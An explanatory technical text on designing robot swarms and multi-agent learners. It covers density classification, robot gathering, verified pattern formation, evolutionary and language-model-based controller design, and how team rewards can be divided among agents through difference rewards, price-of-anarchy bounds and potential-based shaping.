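Suppose a rule did change the number of 1s, for example by turning a ring of five cells, 11010, into one with four 1s. A larger ring made of 100 copies of 11010 in a row, followed by 110 extra 0s, has 300 1s and 310 0s, so the correct answer is 0. After one step, every copy except those near the two ends of the row has gained a 1, and the ring has about 400 1s and 210 0s. The cells keep no record of the earlier pattern, so a perfect rule would have to classify the new pattern correctly too. It would fill the ring with 1s, which is the wrong answer for the original ring.

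Similar constructions rule out any other change in the number of 1s. A perfect rule would therefore have to keep that number constant, so it could never make a mixed ring uniform.

The four-state protocol avoids this problem because an agent can change its answer without changing the balance of strong votes. A cell with only two states cannot store a record separate from its answer.

Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, solved the density classification task by running two rules in sequence. The first is a traffic rule, which moves each 1 one cell to the right if that cell holds a 0. This keeps the number of 1s constant and spreads them out until no two minority symbols are adjacent. The second is the three-cell majority rule, which spreads the majority symbol from places where two copies of it are adjacent. According to Chau's *Classifying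 Rational Densities Using Two One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, the number of steps depends on the size of the ring. The cells therefore need a shared clock and a step count that no cell can find out by looking at its neighbours.

Randomness helps only partly with density classification. *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) reports that randomly mixing a traffic rule with a majority rule can make the probability of error as small as desired. Bušić and colleagues proved that no random two-state rule can reduce that probability to zero for every ring.

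### Two robots that can't meet

Simple agents cannot reach some goals even when those goals require no counting. Suppose two identical robots on a plane have to meet, at any point. In each round, an opponent activates one robot or both, but may not leave either out forever. An activated robot looks at where the other is, computes a destination and moves there. The robots remember nothing from earlier rounds and have no common compass. Suzuki and Yamashita proved that no deterministic rule guarantees they will meet.

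Aspnes sketches the argument. Each robot sees the same thing, one other robot some distance away, so both follow the same instruction. If both are active, they meet only if told to go to the midpoint. If one is active, it reaches the other only if told to go to the other's position. No instruction works in both cases, so an opponent that chooses which robots to activate can keep them apart. If the robots head for the midpoint, the opponent activates one at a time, and the distance keeps halving without reaching zero. If each heads for the other's position, the opponent activates both and they swap places.

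Large swarms can have the same problem. If 100 robots start with 50 on each of two points, the opponent can activate all the robots in a group together, so the two groups behave like two robots. *A Certified Universal Gathering Algorithm for Oblivious Mobile Robots* (2015) notes that more than two robots can gather if they start at separate positions and each can tell how many robots stand on a point.

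For two robots, several small additions are enough:

- **Memory.** Both robots aim for the midpoint, and one that has moved there alone waits for the other. The robots must then store something reliably between rounds.
- **A compass.** Both go to the more northerly of the two starting positions. The compasses needn't be accurate. *The Gathering Problem for Two Oblivious Robots with Unreliable Compasses* (2011) gives a method that works if each has a fixed error of less than 90 degrees, and none exists at 90.
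- **A coin.** An active robot goes to the other's position on heads and stays put on tails. Whether one robot is active or both, they meet with probability one half in each round. After ten rounds the chance that they are still apart is about one in a thousand, but no number of rounds guarantees a meeting.
- **A common clock.** If both robots are active in every round, they simply meet at the midpoint.

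Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, consider a common clock realistic for drones of the same type, because they work at a similar pace. But with a common clock, identical robots without randomness can never separate if they start on the same point, because they always move together.

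## How are rules for single robots derived from a goal for the swarm?

Most designers find their rules by trial and error. They write a rule for one robot, simulate the swarm, and change the rule until the swarm behaves as they want. *Property-driven design for swarm robotics* (Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues, 2012) calls this "code-and-fix". It can be slow and relies completely on the designer's ingenuity. It also doesn't reveal when the swarm lacks a property that nobody thought to test.

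### Checking a model before writing the code

Brambilla and colleagues propose to start from the goal instead. Their method has four phases:

1. State formally which properties the swarm must have.
2. Build a simple model of the whole swarm, check it against those properties, and improve it until it has them.
3. Write the robots' code with the model as a guide, and test it in a detailed simulation.
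4. Run the code on real robots.

If the simulation or the robots behave differently from the model, the designer corrects the model and checks the properties again.

The test case is gathering. Robots wander over a white floor with two black spots, each big enough for all of them. They have no map and don't know where the others are. The whole swarm must end up on the same spot, but it can be either one. This is a collective goal, although it sounds like an instruction to each robot. A robot on either spot could be part of a successful run, but a swarm with robots on both spots has failed.

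Brambilla and colleagues wrote two properties in probabilistic temporal logic. The first is that the probability of all robots sharing a spot within 1,000 seconds should be as high as possible. The second is that once the robots share a spot, they should stay together for at least ten seconds with a probability of at least 0.67.

The model tracks the number of robots on each of the two spots and the number elsewhere, rather than individual robots. At each step, a wandering robot's chance of entering a spot equals the fraction of the floor that the spot covers. PRISM, a model checker, then computes the probability of success, and can do so for many settings of a rule to find the best setting.

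They first tried a rule in which a robot stops on any black spot and leaves with a fixed probability per step. It did badly, even with the best probability they could find with PRISM. They replaced it with a rule that resembles the way cockroaches gather, in which a robot is likely to leave if it has few neighbours and to stay if it has many.

| Robots | Fixed chance of leaving: success in the model | Chance depends on neighbours: success in the model | The improved rule in simulation |
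|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100 of 100 runs |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 53 of 100 runs |
| 50 | below 0.0001 | 0.25 | 2 of 100 runs |

Ten real robots then gathered in time, and stayed together, in ten runs out of ten.

The method saved work here because the designers could reject the bad rule before writing any robot code. But the model greatly overestimated how well the larger swarms would perform. Real and simulated robots lose time avoiding each other, and those that have stopped on a spot block others. Brambilla and colleagues lowered the model's probability of entering a spot until its results roughly matched the simulation. Interference between robots plausibly explains the mismatch, but they chose the correction after seeing the simulation results, so the agreement isn't a successful prediction. The trial with real robots used the one swarm size for which the original model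 had been about right.

People had the idea of making the number in each rule depend on neighbours, and PRISM only found the best number. Translating the model into robot code was easy here because each robot is in one of the three places where the model counts robots. Brambilla and colleagues expect this step to need expertise for more complicated swarms.

Models based on counts aren't enough for structural goals. Coppola (2021) points out in *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms* that these models usually assume robots are spread evenly, which can't be true of robots that have to form a particular shape.

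### Compiling a building into traffic rules

For some structural goals, software can produce the local rules from a description of the finished result. One example is TERMES, a termite-inspired construction system by Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal. Its small robots carry bricks and climb over the structure as they build it. The user supplies the design, and nobody decides which robot places which brick.

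A robot can climb only one brick's height at a time and can't push a brick into a gap between two others. If the robots filled the sites in an arbitrary order, they would soon leave a step too high to climb or a gap they couldn't fill.

Before work starts, a compiler, a program that translates a description into instructions, gives each pair of neighbouring sites a one-way direction of travel, so that all traffic flows from one entrance, across the structure and off again. Every robot gets the same traffic plan. The robots also share a reference point, a first "seed" block, and Coppola explains that they can use it to work out where the other blocks go. A robot brings in a block, follows the directions of travel and compares the heights of the stacks around it. It adds the block only if those heights satisfy a condition that rules out cliffs and gaps. Then it leaves to fetch another.

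If the compiler finds a suitable traffic plan, any number of robots, working at any pace, are guaranteed to finish the structure without building themselves into a dead end. The guarantee assumes that the robots place their bricks correctly and keep track of where they are. Some designs have no suitable plan, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Patterns from eight neighbouring squares

*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm of Anonymous, Homogeneous, Non-Communicating, Reactive Robots* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses no seed. Its robots are identical, have no memory, can't communicate and don't know where they are. Each one knows which way is north and sees which of the eight squares around it contain another robot, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible views.

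The designer draws the pattern, and a program derives the rules:

1. List every combination of a view and a move to one of the eight squares.
2. Delete every move into an occupied square, and every move after which the robot and its old neighbours would no longer be connected.
3. Note which view each robot has in the finished pattern, and delete all moves for those views.

A robot picks at random from the moves that remain for its present view. If none remain, it stays where it is.

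Suppose four robots have to form a small triangle, with three in a row from west to east and the fourth directly north of the middle one. They should stop moving when they have these views:

| Place in the triangle | Where the robot sees neighbours |
|---|---|
| West end | east, north-east |
| Middle | west, north, east |
| East end | west, north-west |
| Top | south-west, south, south-east |

The west-end robot needs a neighbour to its north-east that sees a robot to its own south-west, and only the top robot has that view. The middle and east-end robots need the top robot for the same reason, and the top robot needs all three of them. So four robots whose views are all on this list must form the triangle.

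This pattern can therefore be split into tests on single robots if the swarm has exactly four robots. With eight, two separate triangles would pass all the tests. The method depends on finding out whether a pattern can be split this way, and connectedness can't be.

Coppola and colleagues prove that if only one robot moves at a time, robots never collide and the swarm never breaks apart. They also prove that a pattern that passes a set of computer checks will eventually form from any connected starting arrangement.

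The checks have to exclude two kinds of failure, which Coppola calls deadlock and livelock. In a deadlock, every robot has stopped but the swarm has the wrong shape. To exclude this, a program searches for other ways the stopped robots could fit together, and the search grows with the size of the swarm. In a livelock, the swarm goes through the same wrong shapes forever. To exclude livelock, it's enough to check the 256 views and the ways one can turn into another, so the work doesn't grow with the swarm. Roughly, the conditions ensure that some robot can eventually leave its neighbours without disconnecting them, and can then move around the others to any open place.

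Robots that eventually form the desired pattern can take a very long time to do so. In Coppola's idealised simulations, 20 robots needed at least about 250,000 moves to form a cross. Forbidding more of the moves made triangles form much faster, but it also made a hexagon impossible, as the theory predicted.

A straight line fails the checks, even though it looks like the easiest pattern. The robots at its ends have only one neighbour, so the conditions can't rule out a livelock. Lines did form in the simulations, which means the checks are stricter than necessary. Their strictness is partly justified, though, because a swarm meant to form a slanted line can also get stuck in the shape of a slanted H.

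The proof also assumes perfect sensing, a flat grid and the right number of robots. Nobody can make real robots take turns across a whole swarm, so each robot instead waits while it sees a neighbour moving. In Coppola and colleagues' simulation without a grid, robots following this rule formed the four-robot triangle in all 50 runs and a nine-robot triangle in 49 out of 50. In the remaining run, two robots that couldn't see each other moved at about the same time, and the swarm split.

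### Programming the whole network at once

*Macroprogramming* means writing one program for a whole group of devices and letting software work out what each device does. Casadei and colleagues describe *aggregate computing*, a prominent version that researchers have developed for more than ten years. Its programs deal with values spread over the network, such as every robot's distance from a base station. To compute these values, each robot repeatedly runs the same short calculation on its own sensor readings and its neighbours' latest messages.

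For distance, measured in radio links, the calculation is simple. The base station always has the value 0. Every robot takes the smallest value among its neighbours and adds 1. Here are three robots in a chain, starting with values that are nonsense:

| Round | Base station | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

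After three rounds the values are correct and stay correct. A calculation that does this from any starting values is *self-stabilising*. If a robot joins, leaves or restarts with a corrupted memory, the values become correct again.

Another building block collects information. Each robot adds its contribution to what it has received and passes the total to a neighbour closer to the base. If every robot contributes 1, the total that reaches the base is the number of robots linked to it. Comparing this total with the number of robots sent out shows whether the swarm is still in one piece.

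Several of the same researchers have proved that programs built from self-stabilising blocks, in the ways their language allows, are also self-stabilising, so a designer can combine the blocks without a new proof each time. The result holds only if the devices keep running and exchanging messages, and if the network and sensor readings stop changing for long enough. Until then, the computed values may be wrong. The proof covers what the robots compute, not where they go. If they steer by these values, their movements change the network, so in a fast-moving swarm the calculation may never settle.

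### Letting a computer search for the rules

So far, somebody has had to understand the goal well enough to break it down into rules for single robots. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021), Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues observe that no general method exists for this. They consider optimisation the only truly general approach, because it avoids having to break the goal down. The designer writes a formula that scores the swarm's performance, and a computer searches for robot behaviour with a high score.

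In *neuro-evolution*, a neural network controls each robot. A basic version works like this:

1. Generate a collection of networks with random connection strengths, or weights.
2. Copy one network into every robot of a simulated swarm, run the mission and record the score. Do the same for each of the others.
3. Keep the networks with the best scores, and make slightly altered copies of them.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

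The networks can be quite small. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* describes those of a method called EvoStick, which have 50 weights connecting 25 inputs (mostly readings of obstacles, light, floor colour and nearby robots) directly to two outputs, the wheel speeds. The number of weights rises quickly with the robots' abilities. The corresponding network in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* has 427 weights, for robots that coordinate by leaving marks on the ground.

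AutoMoDe, short for automatic modular design, searches a much smaller set of possibilities. People write a list of simple behaviours, such as "walk at random", "go towards the light" and "stop", and a list of conditions, such as "the floor is black" or "few robots are nearby". These lists stay the same from one mission to the next. For each mission, the computer selects which behaviours to use, which conditions make a robot switch between them, and how likely each switch is.

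Both methods design controllers in simulation, and these perform worse on real robots, a loss called the *reality gap*. Hasselmann and colleagues measured it with a swarm of 20 robots on five missions, including foraging and gathering on one of two spots. They compared several neuro-evolutionary methods, some very sophisticated, with a version of AutoMoDe called Chocolate. Every method used the same simulator and number of simulation runs, and designed controllers ten times for each mission. A random walk served as the baseline.

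In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. On real robots, they did only marginally better than the random walk, and the differences between simple and sophisticated evolutionary methods disappeared. Chocolate's controllers also did worse on real robots than in simulation, but their performance dropped much less.

The random walk performed about the same in simulation and in reality, so a poor simulator can't be the whole explanation. Hasselmann and colleagues point to *overfitting*, which means adapting to accidental features of the training conditions. In their simulator, robots slip along walls and past each other, while real robots get stuck. Simulated robots are also identical, whereas real ones differ slightly in their sensors and motors. A search over all possible networks can find behaviour that scores well only because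 of such details. Chocolate can only combine ready-made behaviours, and far fewer of those combinations depend on quirks of the simulator.

*Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) lists these remedies: recording real sensor data for the simulator, adding noise, and continuing the evolution on the robots themselves. But every method in Hasselmann and colleagues' comparison already used noise and varied starting positions in training, so those two precautions weren't enough.

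Building behaviours from a list of pieces makes AutoMoDe robust, but it can't produce a behaviour that needs a piece missing from the list. Chocolate's results show that its pieces were sufficient for these five missions, but the limit might matter a lot for a mission that needs something new. Evolution sometimes works too. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024), both approaches produced robot shepherds that effectively coordinated a group of pre-programmed robot sheep.

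A person can also look at the results of the search, change some settings and run it again. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* calls this semi-automatic design and notes that its quality depends on the designer, as it does with trial and error.

Coppola's method is a compromise between search and analysis. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts how likely a robot is to choose each action, and it scores a rule by how often a single robot would be in a desired local situation. This takes far less computing than simulating the swarm, and Coppola used it for reaching agreement, forming patterns and gathering. The method helps only if the swarm achieves its goal when its robots are in the desired local situations, so in later work Coppola trained a neural network to estimate the swarm's performance from what its robots sense.

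### Showing the swarm what to do

Writing a good score is hard, and sometimes it's easier to show the desired result. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes examples of good behaviour and infers a score that would explain them. Demo-Cho, a swarm method published in 2023, combines this with Chocolate. The designer shows where the robots should be at the end of the mission. The program searches for a score that rates these examples above what the current swarm does, and Chocolate designs a new controller for that score. These two steps repeat until the swarm's final positions resemble the examples.

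This has worked for goals about where robots end up. But a few final positions fit many goals. If the examples show all the robots close together on a black spot, the designer may have cared about the spot, the closeness, or both. The examples also don't show what must not happen on the way.

### Language models as swarm programmers

With a language model, the designer can describe the goal in ordinary words. The system in *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes about ten minutes to get from an instruction to robots running the code. A language model first turns the instruction into a list of things a robot must or mustn't do, then plans a set of small functions that satisfy these constraints, writes the code, and reviews it. A model that can interpret video then suggests corrections based on a simulation, and a person can add comments before the code goes to the robots.

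The first of those steps, turning a goal for the group into conditions on its members, is an old problem. When it is difficult, GenSwarm can run part of the program on a central control station. In the task of surrounding a moving target at equal distances, one of the six functions runs on the station and assigns each robot its place on the circle. The other five run on the robots. Real robots in these experiments also relied on a motion-capture system in the room to perceive their surroundings, although each received only local information.

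In 1,000 simulated trials over ten tasks, GenSwarm succeeded 81% of the time with OpenAI's o1-mini. On six tasks with GPT-4o, it scored 74%, compared with 40% for an earlier method of writing robot code and 31% for a general system for writing software. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

For the gathering task, however, Ji and colleagues count a trial as successful if every robot has its nearest neighbour within a distance of 1. Robots that gather in separate pairs scattered around the arena would pass that test. This is the same mistake as writing "every robot has a neighbour" for "the swarm is in one piece". The success rate for this task may therefore be too high, and a better programmer wouldn't fix that because the fault is in the test.

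*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) lets an untrained person control a swarm with hand gestures. The person demonstrates a gesture and describes what the robots should do in response, and a language model writes the code that each robot runs. People used the system to steer 50 simulated robots through a maze and to split them into two groups. In a separate test of the gesture tracking, the system identified 619 of 656 gestures correctly. Control is still central, since a person decides and a station broadcasts the gesture to all robots. The paper leaves swarms that organise themselves to future work.

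Some evidence suggests that language models have struggled with this harder case. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) finds that the most successful systems for moving robots in formation have the model write a lasting program that ordinary software then runs. Asking the model for each next move works much worse when there are obstacles or more than a handful of robots. In early tests without a central controller, where every robot had its own language model, some robots drifted to the middle of the group when they should have stayed on its edge. Hand-written rules can still be better. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) reports a comparison in which a classic flocking algorithm beat versions written by language models, though the models' version of an ant-inspired search algorithm beat the classic one.

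Other systems limit what the model can write. *MinionsLLM* (2025) argues against generating raw code, because a small change in a programming language or library can break it, and favours *behaviour trees*, which arrange ready-made checks and actions in a branching plan. *CommandSwarm* (2026) has language models write such trees for swarms, rejects badly formed trees, and allows only actions on an approved list. This screening can stop a robot from doing something forbidden, but it can't show that robots doing only permitted things will achieve the goal together.

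### What the designer has to supply

| Method | The designer's part | Goals it has handled | Support for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-driven design | Formal properties, a model, and ideas for the rule | Gathering and foraging, stated as counts | Exact check of the model; the robots may differ from it |
| TERMES | A drawing of the structure | Buildings that have a suitable traffic plan | Proof for any number of robots, if they make no errors |
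| Provable patterns | A drawing of the pattern | Small shapes, while staying connected | Proof without a time limit, if one robot moves at a time |
| Aggregate computing | A program made of tested blocks | Distances, counts and other values across a network | Proof of the final values, once the network holds still |
| Neuro-evolution | A score and a simulator | Anything with a score, at least in simulation | Tests only; large losses on real robots |
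| AutoMoDe | A score, a simulator and a list of behaviours | Gathering, foraging, shepherding and similar missions | Tests only; smaller losses on real robots |
| Language models | A description in words, and a way to test the code | Formations, flocking, exploration and others, often with central help | Tests only |

The proofs cover narrow classes of goals, and the methods that work with almost any goal are supported only by test results. Some researchers would like to combine the two. Brambilla and colleagues suggest using artificial evolution to find the individual rules once a model of the swarm has the right properties. Ji and colleagues expect that language models alone won't be enough for more complex tasks, and suggest adding reinforcement learning with several learners. The designer would then also have to choose each robot's reward.

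## How can a reward for the whole group be divided among learning agents?

The simplest approach is to leave the reward undivided and give every agent the same score for the joint result, which is called a *team reward*. An agent can then raise its own reward only by raising the team's, so no agent learns to work against the group. However, *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) points out that an agent receives the same reward for a useful action, a redundant one and one that had no effect. Working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result is called *credit assignment*.

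### Why agents learn slowly from a team reward

A learning agent varies its actions at random and does more of whatever seems to raise its reward. The other agents are varying their actions at the same time, and this also moves the team score. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give an approximate formula for the noise in the signal from which one of N agents learns:

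variance ≈ σ²(own experiments) + (N − 1) × σ²(one other agent's experiments)

If all agents are equally noisy, each one causes a tenth of the variation in the group's reward when the team has ten agents, and a thousandth when it has a thousand. An agent in the larger team needs about a hundred times as much data to learn equally well.

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that better learning methods can't fully remove this problem if they use only the team reward. Suppose each of n agents has two buttons, one right and one wrong, and the team score is the fraction of agents that pressed the right one. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of right buttons. Each trial yields one of n + 1 scores, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records. In the worst case, the agents need at least about 0.32n / ln(n + 1) trials to get a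 nearly perfect result.

If each agent saw its own result, one trial would be enough, since an agent that pressed the wrong button could switch to the other.

Bagnell and Ng's example is a city with 100,000 traffic lights that learn from one citywide score per day. They estimate that learning would take around 100,000 days, ignoring the logarithm and the constant in their formula. The full formula gives about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years. With a separate score for each light, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of lights, provided that each light directly affects only a few neighbours and that the lights try out enough different actions. To get this result, the learning program uses the separate scores to build a model of the whole city, then looks for the behaviour with the best total score, rather than having each light maximise its own.

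### Why local rewards mislead

A *local reward* scores an agent on what happens at its own position. It is much less noisy than a team reward, but an agent can often raise it without helping the team.

Suppose three robots have to cover sites worth 10, 6 and 4, and the team's score is the total value of the sites with at least one robot. If each robot received the full value of its own site, all three would go to the site worth 10, and the team would score 10 instead of the possible 20.

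Dividing each site's value equally among the robots there is an obvious fix, but it can discourage a move that would help the team. Suppose robots 1 and 2 are at the site worth 10 and robot 3 is at the site worth 6, so the team scores 16. Robot 1 receives 5 and would receive only 4 at the empty site, so it stays, even though moving would raise the team's score to 20.

Equal sharing is fair in the sense that it gives each robot its *Shapley value*, which is the amount the robot adds to the score, averaged over all the orders in which the robots could have arrived. Whichever of robots 1 and 2 arrives first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each robot's average is 5. The rewards also add up to exactly the team score, but neither this nor the fairness of the split gives robot 1 a reason to move.

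### Two criteria and the reward that follows from them

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked out what a good individual reward requires in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) and related papers. They use two criteria:

- A reward is *factored* if, while the other agents' actions stay the same, any change in an agent's action that raises its reward also raises the team score, and the reverse.
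- A reward is *learnable* to the extent that it depends on the agent's own action and not on what the others do. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio.

A team reward is perfectly factored, but agents in a large group have trouble learning from it. They learn more easily from an equal share of a site's reward, though that share isn't factored.

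To get both properties, write G(a) for the team score when the agents take the joint action a, and a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i. Start with the team reward and subtract something that doesn't depend on agent i's action:

reward of agent i = G(a) − h(a₋ᵢ)

This is factored for any choice of h. When only agent i changes its action, h stays the same, so the agent's reward and the team score change by the same amount. That leaves h free to cancel as much of the other agents' influence as possible. A natural choice is the score that the others would have achieved on their own:

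Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

This is the *difference reward*. Wolpert and Tumer call it "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

For robot 1, the subtracted term is always 16, because robots 2 and 3 cover the sites worth 10 and 6 without it.

| Robot 1's choice | Team reward | Equal share of its site | Difference reward |
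|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the site worth 10 | 16 | 5 | 16 − 16 = 0 |
| Join robot 3 at the site worth 6 | 16 | 3 | 16 − 16 = 0 |
| Move to the empty site worth 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 − 16 = 4 |

With the difference reward, robot 1 gets 0 for staying and 4 for moving, so it moves. The team reward ranks the three choices the same way. However, if the team also covered a hundred other sites with robots coming and going, the gain of 4 would be hard to notice in the team reward, while robot 1's difference reward would still be 0 or 4.

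The cancellation isn't always complete. Robot 1's difference reward for the site worth 10 still depends on whether robot 2 is there. It should, because robot 1's usefulness depends on that too. In general, according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, no set of rewards can be both factored and completely free of other agents' influence.

A robot's difference reward is calculated from what the other robots are doing now, so it is a reliable guide only if robots change their choices one at a time, or at least rarely together. For example, robots 1 and 2 both have a difference reward of 0, and each would gain 4 by moving alone to the empty site. If both move at once, they leave the site worth 10 empty and the score drops to 10.

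### Where a group can get stuck

If robots move one at a time, every move that raises a robot's difference reward raises the team score by the same amount. The number of possible arrangements is finite, so these moves must eventually stop. The group is then in a *Nash equilibrium*, an arrangement in which no agent can raise its reward by changing only its own action.

An equilibrium is not always the best arrangement. Suppose robot 1 can cover site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 9. Robot 2 can cover site A or site C, worth 0.

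| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Team score | Difference reward of robot 1 | Difference reward of robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A | A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | C | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | A | 19 | 9 | 10 |

If robot 1 starts at A and robot 2 at C, robot 1 would lose by moving to B, and robot 2 would gain nothing by moving to A. The group can therefore settle at 10 when 19 is possible. To reach 19, robot 1 has to give up the better site so that robot 2 can take it. Robot 2 might still move to A by chance, since it gets nothing at either site. But if site C were worth 1, robot 2 would also lose by moving first, and the group would stay at 11.

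A team reward has the same problem, because it ranks each robot's choices in the same way as the difference reward.

The loss has a limit, though. The *price of anarchy* is the team score in the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible score, taking the worst case over a whole class of problems. (Despite the name, a higher number is better.) For covering sites with difference rewards, the price of anarchy is one half, and the reason is short:

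1. Take any equilibrium, and list the sites that the best arrangement covers but this one doesn't.
2. For each site on the list, pick a robot that covers it in the best arrangement. That robot could move there now and receive the site's full value. It doesn't gain by moving, so its present reward must be at least as large.
3. The robots' difference rewards never add up to more than the team score, because a robot is rewarded only for a site that it covers alone.
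4. The missing sites are therefore worth no more in total than the present score, so the best score is at most twice the present one.

In the example, the missing site, B, is worth 9 and robot 1 receives 10. If site B were worth 9.99, the group could settle at 10 out of a possible 19.99, so this reward cannot guarantee more than half of the possible total.

The same bound holds for other team scores that are *submodular*, which means that an agent's contribution never grows when others join. For example, a second camera in a room adds less than the first. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, trace the general theorem to Vetta, who proved it in 2002. Under this theorem, every equilibrium reaches at least half of the best score if the score is submodular and never falls when agents add something, and if the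 individual rewards meet certain conditions, which difference rewards do.

Many collective goals aren't submodular. Suppose a load is worth 10 but takes two robots to lift. Neither robot gains anything by going to the load alone, so the group can stay at 0 forever. Connectedness has the same difficulty when it takes two robots in a row to bridge the gap between two halves of a swarm, because the first to move into the gap earns nothing. One remedy Moghaddasi describes, D++, calculates an agent's score with imaginary copies of that agent added. A robot standing beside the load then gets credit because a second robot like it would make the lift possible.

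### Rewards with better guarantees

If the designer doesn't insist on a factored reward, the guarantee can exceed one half. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study rules that give each robot a fraction of its site's value, depending only on how many robots are there. Their formulas give these results when up to ten robots can choose the same site:

| Rule | Fraction if alone | Fraction each if two | Fraction each if three | Worst equilibrium reaches at least | Best equilibrium reaches at least |
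|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 53% | 53% |
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Rule with the best worst case | 1 | 0.418 | 0.254 | 63% | 63% |

The percentages are shares of the best possible score. As the group grows, the share guaranteed by the rule with the best worst case approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. No fast centralised algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for a large class of problems widely thought to have none.

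With this rule, the two robots are no longer stuck at 10. Robot 2 now receives 4.18 for joining robot 1 at site A, which is more than 0. Robot 1's reward there drops to 4.18, so it moves to site B for 9, and the team scores 19.

But the rule makes the best arrangement unstable when the sites are worth 10, 6 and 4. With one robot at each site, the team gets the maximum of 20. The robot at the site worth 4 can raise its own reward to 4.18 by joining the robot at the site worth 10, which lowers the team's total to 16. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that, among rules of this kind, only the difference reward always keeps the best arrangement stable, and any rule that guarantees more than half of the maximum makes it unstable in some problems.

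The difference reward therefore has a slightly worse guarantee than equal sharing. A designer might still prefer it, because a robot that improves its own difference reward never lowers the team score, as long as no other robot moves at the same time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues remove the trade-off by letting each robot also learn the value of the best uncovered site in a wider neighbourhood. If the robot can cover a site at least that good, it uses the difference reward. Otherwise it uses the rule with the best worst case. In the second example, robot 2 would learn that a site worth 9 is empty and out of its reach, so it would go to A, which would make robot 1 move to B. This combination has the 63% guarantee and also makes the best arrangement stable.

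For other scores that add up over sites or similar resources, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, compute a rule's exact price of anarchy and find the rule with the best one. They do both by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The guarantees apply only once the group has reached an equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues note that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in general, so a large group may take a very long time to reach one.

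### Hints that leave the equilibria unchanged

A designer often knows roughly which situations are promising and wants to reward agents for reaching them. But poorly chosen extra rewards can change what the agents learn to do. For example, a robot that gets a bonus each time it approaches a site can keep collecting bonuses by going back and forth.

*Potential-based reward shaping* avoids this. The designer gives every state s of the system a number Φ(s), the potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the system goes from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

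F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's discount factor, a number up to 1 by which it multiplies rewards for each step of delay. A robot gets a bonus when it approaches a site and loses it when it moves away. Over an endless run, the intermediate potentials cancel and the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect that total, so the extra rewards can't change which behaviour is best for the agent, given how the others behave.

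Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping doesn't change the set of Nash equilibria, however many agents receive it. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds the converse that any extra reward based on states that isn't potential-based changes the equilibria in some games.

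But shaping can change *which* equilibrium the agents reach, because it affects what they try first. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a game with two learning agents. The first agent chooses between a safe path, worth 9 to both, and a risky one. On the risky path, the agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe path is an equilibrium, and so are both ways of coordinating on the risky path. The agents played 100,000 rounds in each of 100 repetitions.

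| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To coordinate for 10, in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours coordinating | To coordinate for 10, in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours failing to coordinate | To take the safe path for 9; they never settled on coordinating |
| Bonus for failing to coordinate, not based on a potential | To fail, for −10 in the original game |

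The misleading potential did real damage, but unlike the ordinary bonus, it couldn't make the agents settle on failure, because failure isn't an equilibrium of the original game. For the two robots stuck at 10, shaping would leave that arrangement an equilibrium, and a good potential would only make them more likely to reach 19 while they are still exploring.

### Difference rewards in a simulated wildfire

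Moghaddasi tested difference rewards on a simulated fire that spreads at random across a 64 × 64-cell map. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to limit the damage. Each agent sees only part of the map in detail and chooses among 20 combinations of moving and fighting the fire. The burn score is the time each cell spends burning, up to a cap, averaged over the map.

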